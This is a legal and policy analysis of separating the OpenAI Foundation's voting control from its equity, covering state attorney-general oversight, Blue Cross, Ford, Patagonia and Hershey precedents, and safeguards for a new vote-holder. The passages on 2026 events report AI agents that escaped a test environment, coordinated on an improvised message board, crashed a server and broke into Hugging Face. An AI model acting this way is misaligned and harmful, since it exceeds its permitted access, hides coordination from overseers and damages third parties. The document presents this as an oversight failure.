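The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes under the California memorandum, and the Foundation has agreed to its jurisdiction. If the Foundation planned to transfer Class N without notice, the state could ask this court to delay the transfer until the 21-day notice period had passed. To block it permanently, the state would have to show that the transfer itself was unlawful, for example because it threatened the mission or because directors with a conflict of interest could not prove that it was fair.

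Delaware would normally bring such a claim in the Court of Chancery, whose judges regularly decide whether directors have breached their duties. California could bring its own claim under its charity laws. Two courts could reach different conclusions about the same transfer, so the Foundation would have a strong reason to satisfy both attorneys general before closing, and they would have a reason to agree on which of them should sue.

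Before closing, the most useful remedy is an injunction, a court order that stops the transfer while the case is heard. After closing, a court could order the vote-holder to return the share, remove directors who breached their duties, or make them pay for losses they caused. Courts often protect a buyer who paid a fair price without knowing of a breach, but a vote-holder that received the share as a gift would not have that protection.

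Returning the share would not undo everything done in the meantime. The vote-holder might have replaced the company's board, and the new directors might have issued stock, released a model or signed contracts with outsiders. A court would be reluctant to cancel all of this. A state can therefore stop a bad transfer much more easily than it can repair the damage later, so 21 days' warning is valuable even without a veto.

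If neither state sued, a split might never reach a court. The Foundation has no stockholders who could sue, and a donor would first have to prove that a gift came with restrictions. A Foundation director who disagreed might be able to sue, but nine of the ten directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general can take longer than Musk did, since California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over misuse of charitable assets.

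Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. She is very unlikely to do this over one bad gift, since dissolving the Foundation would probably hurt the public she represents. California could more realistically withdraw its promise not to object to the restructuring, because that promise depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. If the directors already planned in October 2025 to give up control and hid this from California, the state could argue that its promise no longer applied. A plan the board developed later would not raise this problem.

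### The 2024 plan and its reversal

OpenAI's first restructuring plan is the best evidence of how the attorneys general would react to separating the foundation's votes from its shares, because it would also have left the nonprofit with shares but no special votes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control* reports that the nonprofit would have given up control but remained a large stockholder.

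OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to the views of civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described the same talks as "engagement and prompting". Ten days later, in its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI promised to give the nonprofit the powers that the Foundation now has over the company's board.

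It is hard to know how much of the change the two offices caused, because Musk was also suing OpenAI and many outside groups had criticised the plan. OpenAI still needed the offices not to object to its revised plan, so it had a reason to praise them, and Jennings had a reason to claim credit. But keeping the nonprofit in control was one of the three aims she set for her review, and OpenAI agreed to that without either office having to sue.

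The talks continued for almost six months after the reversal. The offices obtained 20 commitments and then let the restructuring go ahead. Obsolete criticises them, arguing that they had the power to block it and that their decision was partly political. According to the newsletter, OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, though Altman later said publicly that OpenAI would not make that threat. The memorandum's commitment to keep both headquarters in California suggests that the state cared whether OpenAI left.

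This history suggests that the attorneys general would try to negotiate over a split and would sue only if the talks failed. It also suggests that OpenAI takes their objections seriously even without a lawsuit.

### How a transfer to another charity would differ

The December plan would have given control to ordinary stockholders. Not For Private Gain points out that if the company had then disregarded the mission, only stockholders could have sued. The attorneys general would have lost most of their influence over the business, because that influence comes from their power over the charity that controls it. If the Foundation gave Class N to another charity with the same mission, the attorneys general could still act against that charity's directors if they misused the votes.

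Jennings's letter of October 2024 supports this distinction. She expressed concern that OpenAI's charitable assets might pass "to private interests without due consideration". An independent charity is not a private interest, and a detailed filing would show that the Foundation had considered the transfer carefully. A transfer to an ordinary company would raise the same concern as the December plan. A transfer to a non-charitable trust would too, unless the Foundation added a restriction the state could enforce.

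The offices also care about control because it helps them demand safety. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board. Obsolete quotes them as saying that OpenAI's charitable mission required the safe release of AI and that they would enforce this. They would probably resist any recipient of control that was harder for them to supervise than the Foundation, whatever it paid.

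An independent vote-holder might also remove the overlap between the two boards, which the offices have already identified as a problem. A vote-holder whose directors had no ties to the company would go well beyond the offices' requirement for a second separate director. But if the nine people who now sit on both boards moved to the vote-holder's board, their conflicts would remain under the new legal structure.

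The attorneys general might still oppose a transfer to a good charity. Their agreements are built around the Foundation, and some of its commitments would lapse once it gave up Class N. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's control would be "paired with an equity stake", and the attorneys general later accepted a restructuring on that basis. They would have to explain to the public why they were letting OpenAI undo this arrangement so soon. The new vote-holder would also have no record as a supervisor.

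Events in 2026 would probably make the review stricter. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain asked whether the Safety and Security Committee had known about earlier, similar failures. If the committee had not known, that might show that the Foundation was too weak an overseer and should hand the job to a body with its own staff. But the attorneys general might also suspect the directors of giving up a responsibility just as it was becoming difficult, and would probably want a full account of the incident before agreeing to anything.

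The 2024 plan is strong evidence that the offices would resist a transfer of control outside the charitable sector, but only weak evidence that they would resist a transfer to another charity. They would more likely bargain over the directors, funding and duties of the charity receiving the votes.

### Who holds the offices

Both officials who negotiated the 2025 agreements are still in office. Rob Bonta won a second term as California's attorney general on 3 November 2026. He had 63.6% of the vote in an early count, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026).

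Jennings was seeking a third four-year term in Delaware. She won the Democratic primary in September (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), and her party won every statewide office in November (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*). The new terms run until January 2031, so a notice filed in the next four years would probably go to the two people who know the agreements best. The California memorandum would also outlast a change of attorney general, because Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California and it ends only if both sides agree in writing.

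Neither attorney general appears to have commented publicly on separating the Foundation's votes from its shares. Their last substantial statements on the Foundation's control of the company appear to date from October 2025, when the restructuring closed. Bonta said he would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if the public needed it.

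## American cases in which a charity's shares and votes were held apart

No attorney general has reviewed a separation of votes from shares at OpenAI, but since the 1930s American charities have held large stakes in companies without controlling the votes. The useful points of comparison with OpenAI are who held the votes, who held the economic interest, who approved the arrangement, and whether a charity gave up votes it already had. The last point matters most because the Foundation already holds votes through its Class N shares.

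### Why Blue Cross insurers separated votes from shares

Blue Cross plans began as nonprofit health insurers, each serving its own territory. In the 1990s several became for-profit companies to raise money from investors. State officials held that the value the nonprofits had built up belonged to the public, and made the insurers transfer it to new foundations, much of it as shares in the converted companies.

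This conflicted with the rules of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which owns the brand and licenses it to each insurer. The association wanted its licensees to be independent of any single interest, and it generally limited any one stockholder to about 5% of the votes, while a new foundation might own 80% of the shares. A summary of the association's standards, published by the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, includes "controlled voting rules for foundation owners". Under these rules, a foundation could keep its shares for a time if it gave up most of its freedom to vote them.

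### California HealthCare Foundation and WellPoint

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold part of it to the public in 1993. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the nonprofit would keep 80 million shares with ten votes each and offer up to 17.25 million shares with one vote each. If it sold them all, it would hold 82% of the stock and about 98% of the votes.

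California regulators first approved this without requiring any payment to charity, then decided it had failed to protect charitable assets. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), the insurer offered $100 million but eventually agreed to give all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion, to two foundations. One of them, the California HealthCare Foundation, received the WellPoint shares. The foundation was a social welfare organisation, so the federal limit on private foundations' business holdings did not apply to it.

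Two documents restricted how the California HealthCare Foundation could vote its shares in WellPoint Health Networks. The foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) limited the shares it could hold outside a voting trust to 50% of the company's voting power until May 1999, 20% until May 2001 and roughly 5% after that. The foundation could keep its remaining shares, but the trustee, a Delaware bank named Wilmington Trust, would vote them. WellPoint's *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (1997) covered the shares outside the trust, except the first 5%. The foundation voted the covered shares itself, but largely as the agreement required.

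In June 1996 Wilmington Trust reported in its *Schedule 13G* (1996) that it could vote 30.4% of WellPoint's stock but sell only 800 shares. The filing does not mention the voting trust, but the figures are consistent with it. With another 50% outside the trust, the foundation would have owned about 80% of WellPoint. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reports that regulators had told Blue Cross to dedicate an 80% stake to charity.

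By August 1997 the foundation's stake had fallen to 43% of the company, or 29,910,000 shares. The voting agreement covered 26,433,651 of them. The other 3,476,349 were almost exactly 5% of the company, the amount the foundation could vote freely. The trust therefore seems to have held no shares, and a contract controlled nearly all the foundation's votes.

Both documents protected WellPoint's board. The foundation and the trustee had to support candidates nominated through the company's own process. Unless the board agreed, they also had to oppose changes to the company's charter and the removal of directors for anything other than serious misconduct, such as fraud. On most other matters, the trustee had to split its votes in the same proportion as the other stockholders, so if 70% of their votes were in favour, 70% of the trustee's had to be too.

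The rules were different for decisions that needed a majority of all outstanding shares, such as mergers. On those, the trustee had to cast all its votes with the majority of votes from outside the trust, which included the foundation's own. The voting agreement did not specify how the foundation had to vote on a merger. If the same rules applied in 1996, the foundation's shares made up about 72% of the votes outside the trust. The foundation had lost control of the board, but it could still largely decide whether stockholders approved a sale.

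If the foundation broke these rules, WellPoint could ask a court to make it vote as promised, a remedy the Delaware Supreme Court did not grant in *Ringling*. Under the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association's *California Blue Cross License Addendum* (1997), WellPoint would also lose the Blue Cross brand ten days after learning of an improper vote, unless it sought a waiver. The foundation's wealth depended on that brand, so it had little reason to break the rules.

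The licence terms also show that the association distrusted foundation directors who had not served on the old Blue Cross board. Until May 2001, former members of that board had to make up a majority of the foundation's directors. The association later relaxed this condition in California HealthCare Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to the Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement*. The foundation could then hold only 20% of WellPoint's voting power outside the trust if former Blue Cross directors fell to half of its board, and about 5% if they became a minority. This meant the foundation could vote fewer shares itself as it became more independent of the old insurer. Supporters of a split at OpenAI want the opposite, because they think independent people should have more power over the company.

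The nonprofit Blue Cross had controlled WellPoint before the conversion, and afterward no charity could freely choose the board. In substance, the charitable sector gave up control and received the full value of the business. The foundation itself formally gave up very little, because its shares were already restricted when it received them.

### Missouri and Wisconsin

The Missouri case began as a dispute over charitable assets. Managed Care, a trade magazine, reported that the state's attorney general, Jay Nixon, accused Blue Cross of moving as much as $500 million to a for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE. A state court ruled against the insurer in 1998, and the two sides settled. Under the deal reported at the time, a new foundation would receive shares while Blue Cross kept the votes on them to discourage hostile takeovers.

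Relias Media's *Missouri Blue Cross health care foundation is held out as national model* reports that consumer advocates told a court-appointed official that the Missouri Blue Cross settlement did not protect the public, and later helped improve it. The attorney general and the state insurance department were parties to RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Amended and Restated Settlement Agreement*. Lewis Rice, a law firm that worked on the case, says the Missouri Supreme Court ruled that the trial court did not have to approve the settlement and had no power to do so.

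On 30 November 2000 the Missouri Foundation for Health acquired 14,962,500 shares, or 80.1% of RightCHOICE. It put 14,029,536 of them in a voting trust at once and kept just under 5% of the votes. RightCHOICE Managed Care's *Voting Trust and Divestiture Agreement* (2000) told the trustee how to vote on each subject:

- for board candidates approved by a majority of the company's independent directors;
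- against removing directors or changing the charter, unless that majority agreed;
- as the foundation directed on a merger that the board had approved and that would leave existing stockholders with less than 50.1% of the combined company;
- as the board recommended on everything else.

Wilmington Trust, again the trustee, had almost no decisions to make. It charged $7,500 to start and $10,000 a year. The trustee could not own more than 1% of the company or share directors or officers with it, but the company could dismiss the trustee and choose its successor. The foundation could not nominate directors or look for a buyer for the whole company, though it could go to court to argue that the board should look for one.

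The Missouri foundation also had to sell enough shares to bring its stake below 50% within three years and below 20% within five, though the association could allow more time. If it missed a deadline, the company would sell the excess shares and pass on the proceeds. The trust was irrevocable until the foundation owned less than 5%.

Wisconsin's insurance commissioner approved the conversion with changes and appointed the new foundation's entire board (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, *Commissioner's Statement*, 2000). The foundation's main job was to turn the insurer's value into money for two medical schools, which had to spend 35% of it on public health. Consumer groups challenged her approval in *ABC for Health, Inc. v. Commissioner of Insurance*, but the conversion went ahead.

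The new company, Cobalt, combined the insurer with a listed affiliate in March 2001. The Wisconsin United for Health Foundation received about 77.5% of the stock and put all of it in a voting trust. Cobalt Corporation's *Form S-3*, a prospectus from July 2002, describes voting rules much like Missouri's. The foundation could also send an observer to board meetings while it owned at least 20%. It had to reduce its stake to below 50% by 23 March 2004 and below 20% by 23 March 2006. In the 2002 offering it planned to sell five million shares, worth $114 million at the recent price of $22.80, and reduce its holding to about 60%.

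WellPoint eventually bought both foundations' insurers. Under WellPoint Health Networks' *Voting Trust Agreement* (2002), the Missouri foundation put WellPoint shares into a new trust. Claims Journal (2003) reported that in September 2003 the Wisconsin foundation voted its stake of about 60% in Cobalt in favour of WellPoint's takeover of the company. That was the one major decision on which the foundation had kept its vote.

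### Founders who divided their shares first

The Ford family separated voting control of Ford Motor Company from most of its economic ownership without negotiating with a regulator. Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son, created the Ford Foundation in 1936. At about the same time, the family divided the company's stock into a non-voting class with 95% of the shares and a voting class with 5%. Henry and Edsel left most of their non-voting shares to the foundation, which came to own nearly 90% of the company. The family kept all the voting shares and avoided a very large estate tax bill.

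By the 1950s the Ford Foundation wanted to diversify its investments, but the New York Stock Exchange would not list non-voting common stock. Ford Motor Company therefore changed its share terms before the January 1956 offering. Shares that the foundation sold became voting shares, while those it kept still had no vote. The Ford family kept 40% of the votes, and other common stockholders received 60%. The foundation sold 10.2 million shares in the offering for about $640 million and sold its last Ford stock in 1974.

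The Ford family received extra shares in return for sharing control. It reportedly got 21 new shares for each old voting share, while holders of non-voting stock got 15. Voting stock had originally made up 5% of the shares and non-voting stock 95%, so the exchange raised the voting class to about 6.9%. That 1.9-point increase is within the 1% to 3% of company value that comparable sales suggest for Class N, although the family gave up only part of its control.

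In the mid-1930s, the cereal maker Will Keith Kellogg put company stock in the W.K. Kellogg Foundation Trust. The trustees voted the shares, and the sole beneficiary was the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a separate grantmaking charity. The trustees were a bank and several individuals, who at times included the foundation's chief executive and the company's chairman. If the trustees could not agree on how to vote, the foundation decided. The foundation could also approve new trustees and, within limits, remove existing ones.

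The Kellogg arrangement lasted about 90 years, until buyers acquired both successors to the Kellogg Company in 2025, so a separate vote-holder can survive for generations. But the charity with the financial interest always had considerable power over Kellogg's vote-holder. A vote-holder at OpenAI would need to be more independent of the Foundation.

The most recent example is Patagonia. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which family members and their advisers oversee. They gave the other 98%, which had no vote, to the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) organisation that spends the company's surplus profits on environmental causes. Of the American examples, this looks most like what supporters of an OpenAI split want, because the trust exists to protect the company's purpose and has no claim to most of its profits.

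The family reportedly paid $17.5 million in gift tax on the voting stock. At the 40% rate, that implies a taxable value of about $44 million for complete control of a company worth about $3 billion. Tax exemptions may have covered part of the gift, and valuations for gift tax tend to be low. Even so, this is another sign that votes without rights to profits can have a low market price.

### Hershey's attempt to sell control

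The Hershey Trust held votes and shares together and tried to sell both. Milton Hershey left his chocolate fortune to a school for orphans. In 2002 the school's trust owned about 31% of the company and had about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each. Its trustees wanted safer and more varied investments, so they invited bids for the company, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion.

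Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to stop the sale because it could harm the town of Hershey. The judge temporarily blocked it in September. The trustees abandoned the sale two weeks later, and an appeals court upheld the judge's order. No court held a full trial on whether selling would have breached the trustees' duties.

Later that year, Pennsylvania passed a law for charitable trusts that control a listed company their founder gave them. Their trustees must notify the attorney general before giving up control, and the attorney general can take the plan to court. The trustees must then prove that they need the deal, for example to keep the company viable or to prevent a serious loss to the trust. The law does not apply to OpenAI, but it gives Pennsylvania much more power than California gets from the 21 days' notice the Foundation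 must give.

Legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's stockholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. In their view, the attorney general protected a town at the expense of the children the trust was meant to help. An attorney general who opposed a sale of Class N would have a better argument, because control of OpenAI directly serves the Foundation's mission, whereas running a school does not require owning a chocolate company. But Hershey's trustees planned to sell to a business, so the case is much less relevant to a gift of votes to another charity.

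### A founder's split and a charity's split

Founders can easily separate votes from profits because they own both. Before giving shares to a charity, a founder may keep the votes, sell them or give them to someone else. Charity law protects only what the charity receives, so the Ford family did not have to show that keeping the votes was good for the Ford Foundation. Tax law can still make such a plan expensive, and since 1969 it has limited how much of a business a private foundation may hold.

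When a charity already owns the votes, its directors must use them for its purpose, and an attorney general can challenge them if they don't. If the Chouinards had given all of Patagonia to a charity, and its directors had later given the voting stock to a family-run trust, the shares would have ended up in much the same places. But the directors would have had to explain why they gave control to insiders without payment.

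| Case | Who held the votes | Who held the money | Who approved it | Did a charity give up votes it had? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WellPoint, 1996 | The foundation and a trustee, both under fixed rules | California HealthCare Foundation | State regulators and the Blue Cross association | The nonprofit insurer did; the new foundation did not |
| RightCHOICE, 2000 | A trustee under fixed rules | Missouri Foundation for Health | The attorney general, the insurance department and the association | The nonprofit insurer did; the new foundation did not |
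| Cobalt, 2001 | A trustee under fixed rules | Wisconsin United for Health Foundation | The insurance commissioner and the association | Mostly no, because the insurer had no stock before it converted |
| Ford, 1936 | The family | Ford Foundation | The family | No |
| Kellogg, 1930s | Trustees | W.K. Kellogg Foundation | The founder | No |
| Patagonia, 2022 | A purpose trust | Holdfast Collective | The family | No |
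| Hershey, 2002 | The school's trust | The school's trust | Nobody; a court stopped the sale | It tried to |

In the Ford, Kellogg and Patagonia cases, founders separated the votes from the shares, whereas the Hershey case concerns votes a charity already held. The insurers' cases have features of both. Their foundations were new and received shares whose votes were already restricted, but the nonprofits they came from had controlled the businesses, so state officials reviewed the change.

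OpenAI's position resembles Hershey's because the Foundation already holds the votes. OpenAI's founders cannot now make the choice that the Chouinards made. Even in October 2025, when the company issued its new shares, separating the votes from the shares would have resembled the insurer cases more than the Patagonia case, because the nonprofit already controlled the business.

### How far the insurer cases support a split at OpenAI

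The insurer cases show that a charity can own most of a company for years without choosing its board, and that state officials may accept this. An arrangement for OpenAI could require the vote-holder to meet Missouri's tests of independence, and its contract could let a court enforce the terms directly, as WellPoint's did. OpenAI has no licensor that could punish a breach by taking away its brand, so an attorney general or another outside body would have to enforce the rules.

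But the trustees mostly voted for candidates approved by the company's own directors. This let the existing board keep itself in office and did not guard anything like a mission. If OpenAI copied these rules, its directors would in effect re-elect themselves, and the split would protect the people the vote-holder should supervise. A useful vote-holder would need the freedom to replace directors who neglected the mission, and Wilmington Trust lacked that freedom.

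The arrangements were also temporary. With about 22% of the company, the Foundation would already meet Missouri's three-year target. To meet the five-year target, it would have to sell a little over two percentage points, worth at least $25 billion at the November valuation. Once its stake fell below 5%, the trust could end. Ending the trust at that point makes sense if the aim is to turn a charity's shares into cash, but OpenAI will need supervision for as long as it develops powerful AI, however few shares the Foundation still owns.

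The insurers' foundations existed after the conversion to provide money for health, so they had little need to choose an insurer's directors. Giving up votes also helped them by preserving the licence that made their shares valuable. The OpenAI Foundation would not gain that benefit. It would also have to show that another body could use control for the mission at least as well as it can, which no insurer's foundation had to do.

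The Missouri and Wisconsin foundations kept a say over mergers because a merger would determine how much money they received. The OpenAI Foundation might want to keep its veto over a sale of the company for the same reason, but a sale could also end the company's commitment to the mission. If the votes were separated from the shares, a sale could require approval from both the Foundation and the vote-holder, so that a good price or a promise about safety would not be enough by itself.

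OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan resembled the insurer model more than a split would, and the attorneys general resisted it even though regulators had accepted similar terms from Blue Cross insurers. A Foundation director could therefore cite the insurer cases to show that separating votes from shares is workable, but those cases only weakly support giving the votes to anyone without a duty to the mission.

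## Keeping the new vote-holder bound to the mission

A vote-holder with more freedom than the insurers' trustees would need other limits. The Foundation's promises to California and Delaware currently limit how it uses its control. The new vote-holder would not have made those promises, so transferring the Class N share could weaken the 2025 agreements even if nobody intended it.

### Which commitments would lapse

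The table sorts the main commitments in the California Attorney General's memorandum by what would happen to them after a transfer.

| Commitment | After the Foundation gives up Class N |
|---|---|
| The Foundation chooses the company's directors | Lapses |
| The Foundation must approve certain acts by the company | Lapses for the Foundation; the certificate may give the right to the new holder |
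| The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission | Survives |
| Members of a Foundation committee are available to meet the attorney general twice a year | Survives |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and only the mission counts on safety and security | Survives until somebody amends the certificate |
| The company publishes yearly reports, keeps a majority of independent directors and reduces risks to teenagers | Survives, but the Foundation could no longer make the company comply |
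| The company gives the Foundation free staff and technology | Probably survives, but the vote-holder may have no right to them |
| The Safety and Security Committee can block the company's actions | Unclear |
| The committee's chair observes the company's board meetings | Unclear |

The first two lapse because the memorandum applies them only while the Foundation holds Class N. Delaware may be stricter, because its Department of Justice lists the Foundation's control among its conditions without mentioning Class N. But Delaware's terms mostly match California's, so the full Statement of No Objection may contain the same limit. If it doesn't, giving up Class N would breach Delaware's condition.

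Separating the votes from the shares would leave several promises about the company formally in place but mostly ineffective. The only parties to the memorandum are the Foundation and California's attorney general. The Foundation can promise that the company will publish a yearly report because the Foundation chooses the company's board. After a split, California could sue the Foundation over a missing report, but the Foundation could not make the company write one. The notice duty also binds only the Foundation, so the new vote-holder could transfer the share without notifying California.

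The mission and the safety rule in the company's certificate would be secure only while someone could veto amendments. If the veto belongs to the Foundation by name and lapses with the transfer, the company's board and a majority of its stockholders could remove both provisions.

The committee's powers are the hardest to predict because they come from two unpublished documents. One is a September 2024 resolution of the Foundation's board, which covers "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". "The Corporation" is the Foundation, which would no longer control the company after a split, so the resolution might stop covering the company's models. The other is the committee's contract with the company, which could cover the models instead, unless it ends when control changes, as many commercial contracts do.

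The Foundation would need California's agreement to move the committee to the vote-holder, because under the memorandum the committee will belong to the Foundation. The safety rule might still apply after the move, since it also covers decisions by "any successor committee", which might include a committee of the vote-holder's board.

### Who could enforce the mission

If the vote-holder were a charity, an attorney general could sue its directors for failing to remove company directors who undermined the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that the attorneys general may lack the will, the resources or the political influence to do this well. Even so, the other recipients would be harder to hold accountable.

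A non-charitable purpose trust does not legally hold its property for the public, so an attorney general would lack the usual reason to step in. Enforcement of the mission would depend on the trust's own enforcer.

The choice of enforcer matters a great deal. According to Fried and Reiter, groups of stockholders who have held enough of Anthropic's equity for long enough can enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They have a strong reason to sue trustees who waste profits but much less reason to sue those who neglect the mission. The Foundation could instead name an enforcer with no shares, such as a retired judge, and set aside money for lawsuits. It could also name an attorney general, who might decline.

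The states would have to rely on a charitable restriction attached to the share to enforce the mission against a social welfare organisation. If an ordinary company held the share without such a restriction, only the company's owners could insist on the mission.

The Foundation could help enforce the mission after a split. Its stake is well above the 2% needed to sue over how the company's directors balance profit against the public benefit. A vote-holder with one share could not sue on these grounds before the company is listed. After a listing, stockholders can also sue if their shares are worth at least $2 million. These cases are hard to win, because a court will uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Replacing the directors would usually be quicker than suing.

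### How well the present oversight works

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments against public information. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule that only the mission may be considered on safety issues, the promise of staff and resources for the Foundation, and the requirement that most directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring and may judge OpenAI harshly, but its main finding is that outsiders can confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

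The break-in at Hugging Face shows why it matters that the new vote-holder stays bound to the mission. By May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing separately were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

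The Safety and Security Committee probably had the power to intervene if it heard about these warnings, because its authority covers the development of models as well as their release. But it seems to lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September. The two delays Kolter described suggest that the committee will act when somebody brings it a model to review, but they don't show that it can find a problem the company has missed or not reported.

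A split alone would not fix this. A vote-holder with part-time directors and no investigators would know as little as the committee does, and it would have to build relationships with the company's staff from the beginning.

### Terms that would protect the mission

Six terms would replace most of what a transfer could weaken.

| Term | What it prevents | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
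| The same purpose clause as the Foundation's | A gradual move to another aim, such as faster growth | The vote-holder amends the clause or justifies its decisions by a different aim |
| An agreement that the vote-holder and the company sign with both states | The loss of promises that only the Foundation made | Somebody misses a notice, report or meeting |
| Return of the votes after a serious breach | A vote-holder keeping control after it abandons the mission | A court finds a breach but the same people keep voting the share |
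| A bar on sale | A private buyer gaining control | The vote-holder borrows against the share or promises its votes to somebody |
| Independence rules | Directors protecting OpenAI's profits or their own careers | A director accepts a job, contract or investment linked to OpenAI |
| Rights to information | Decisions made without the facts | The vote-holder learns of a serious incident from the press |

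Copying the purpose clause would not be enough. Not For Private Gain notes that the company sometimes describes its mission as simply building AGI. OpenAI's Charter contradicts this reading by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company is not legally bound by this promise because the certificate does not include it. The vote-holder's founding documents could tell its directors to treat the promise as part of the mission when they choose the company's board.

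The agreement with the states would be most valuable if the vote-holder were a non-charitable trust, because the attorneys general could sue for breach of contract even if charity law did not apply. The agreement should also require the vote-holder to give notice before any later transfer.

A clause returning the votes after a breach should define breach narrowly. Selling votes or defying a court order would be clear grounds. If the clause covered any decision that harmed the mission, opponents could take every controversial decision to court. The clause should also name someone to vote the share during a lawsuit, such as a court-appointed custodian.

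The restriction on selling the share should be in the company's certificate of incorporation, so that the company can refuse to record a forbidden transfer. Under section 202 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the restriction must also appear prominently on the share certificate, or it may not bind a buyer who did not know about it. The restriction should also cover proxies, loans and voting contracts, because someone could use any of them to gain control without owning the share.

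The independence rules should improve on those in the 2025 agreements, which let the company's board decide which of its own directors are independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs that board, also runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. A written test of independence would cause fewer disputes if an outside body applied it. Directors could also serve a single fixed term, so they wouldn't have to please colleagues to win another.

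Finally, the vote-holder would need its own experts, a right to question the company's staff, and prompt reports of serious incidents. Not For Private Gain calls for the Safety and Security Committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision. If the vote-holder had to do the same, an attorney general could check whether it had considered only the mission.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

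None of these terms would guarantee good judgement. Critics usually worry that guardians, the people appointed to protect a mission, will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but nobody has a reliable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity. If guardians choose their own successors, no one can replace them for poor decisions. They may then hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

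Their first example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finances and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. In July 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

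Several American states sold Unilever securities in response, and years of lawsuits followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. After Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner introduced term limits that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

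The second example is the directors' dismissal of Altman in 2023. When an OpenAI executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. After Altman's return, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe, though they accept that the directors may have had other reasons.

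Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In both cases, the guardians had the legal power to make a decision but could not make it last, because Unilever controlled the ice cream business and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. A vote-holder could face the same problem if it replaced the company's board and the staff refused to work for the new one.

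### Whether a financial stake makes guardians more careful

Separating the votes from the shares would leave the vote-holder without the restraint that Fried and Reiter think the Foundation's stake provides. The conduct of the 2023 board, which oversaw a much smaller stake, is consistent with their view, but no similar board with a large stake has faced the same choice.

The restraint is probably modest, because the directors do not own the money. The temptation to protect the grant budget may be modest for the same reason, but it pushes towards growth. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's present guardians may put profit or growth ahead of the mission. They doubt these guardians will repeat the events of 2023 soon, partly because rivals have caught up and slowing OpenAI alone would do less good. They expect the risk to grow as new people join the board.

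The events of 2026 suggest that too little oversight is a more urgent danger than excessive intervention. Removing the stake would reduce one cause of weak oversight but make excessive intervention somewhat more likely. Removing it would not make the guardians less accountable, because the Foundation's directors already choose their own successors. A vote-holder whose directors came from outside bodies could be more accountable than the present board.

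Procedural rules could replace some of the lost restraint. They could require the vote-holder to hear from the company's management and investors, and then get a two-thirds vote of its own directors, before replacing most of the company's board. The vote-holder would also have to choose the new directors in advance. These rules would slow it down, but they could allow an exception for emergencies and leave the power to stop a model's release quick to use.

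Anthropic's stockholders can override its trustees, a stronger restraint that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Copying it at OpenAI would let investors dismiss the trustees at will, which would bring back the private benefit problem.

### Why the votes are easier to move before a listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a public offering, but said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report cited by Not For Private Gain. This appears to be the latest public information from the company about timing.

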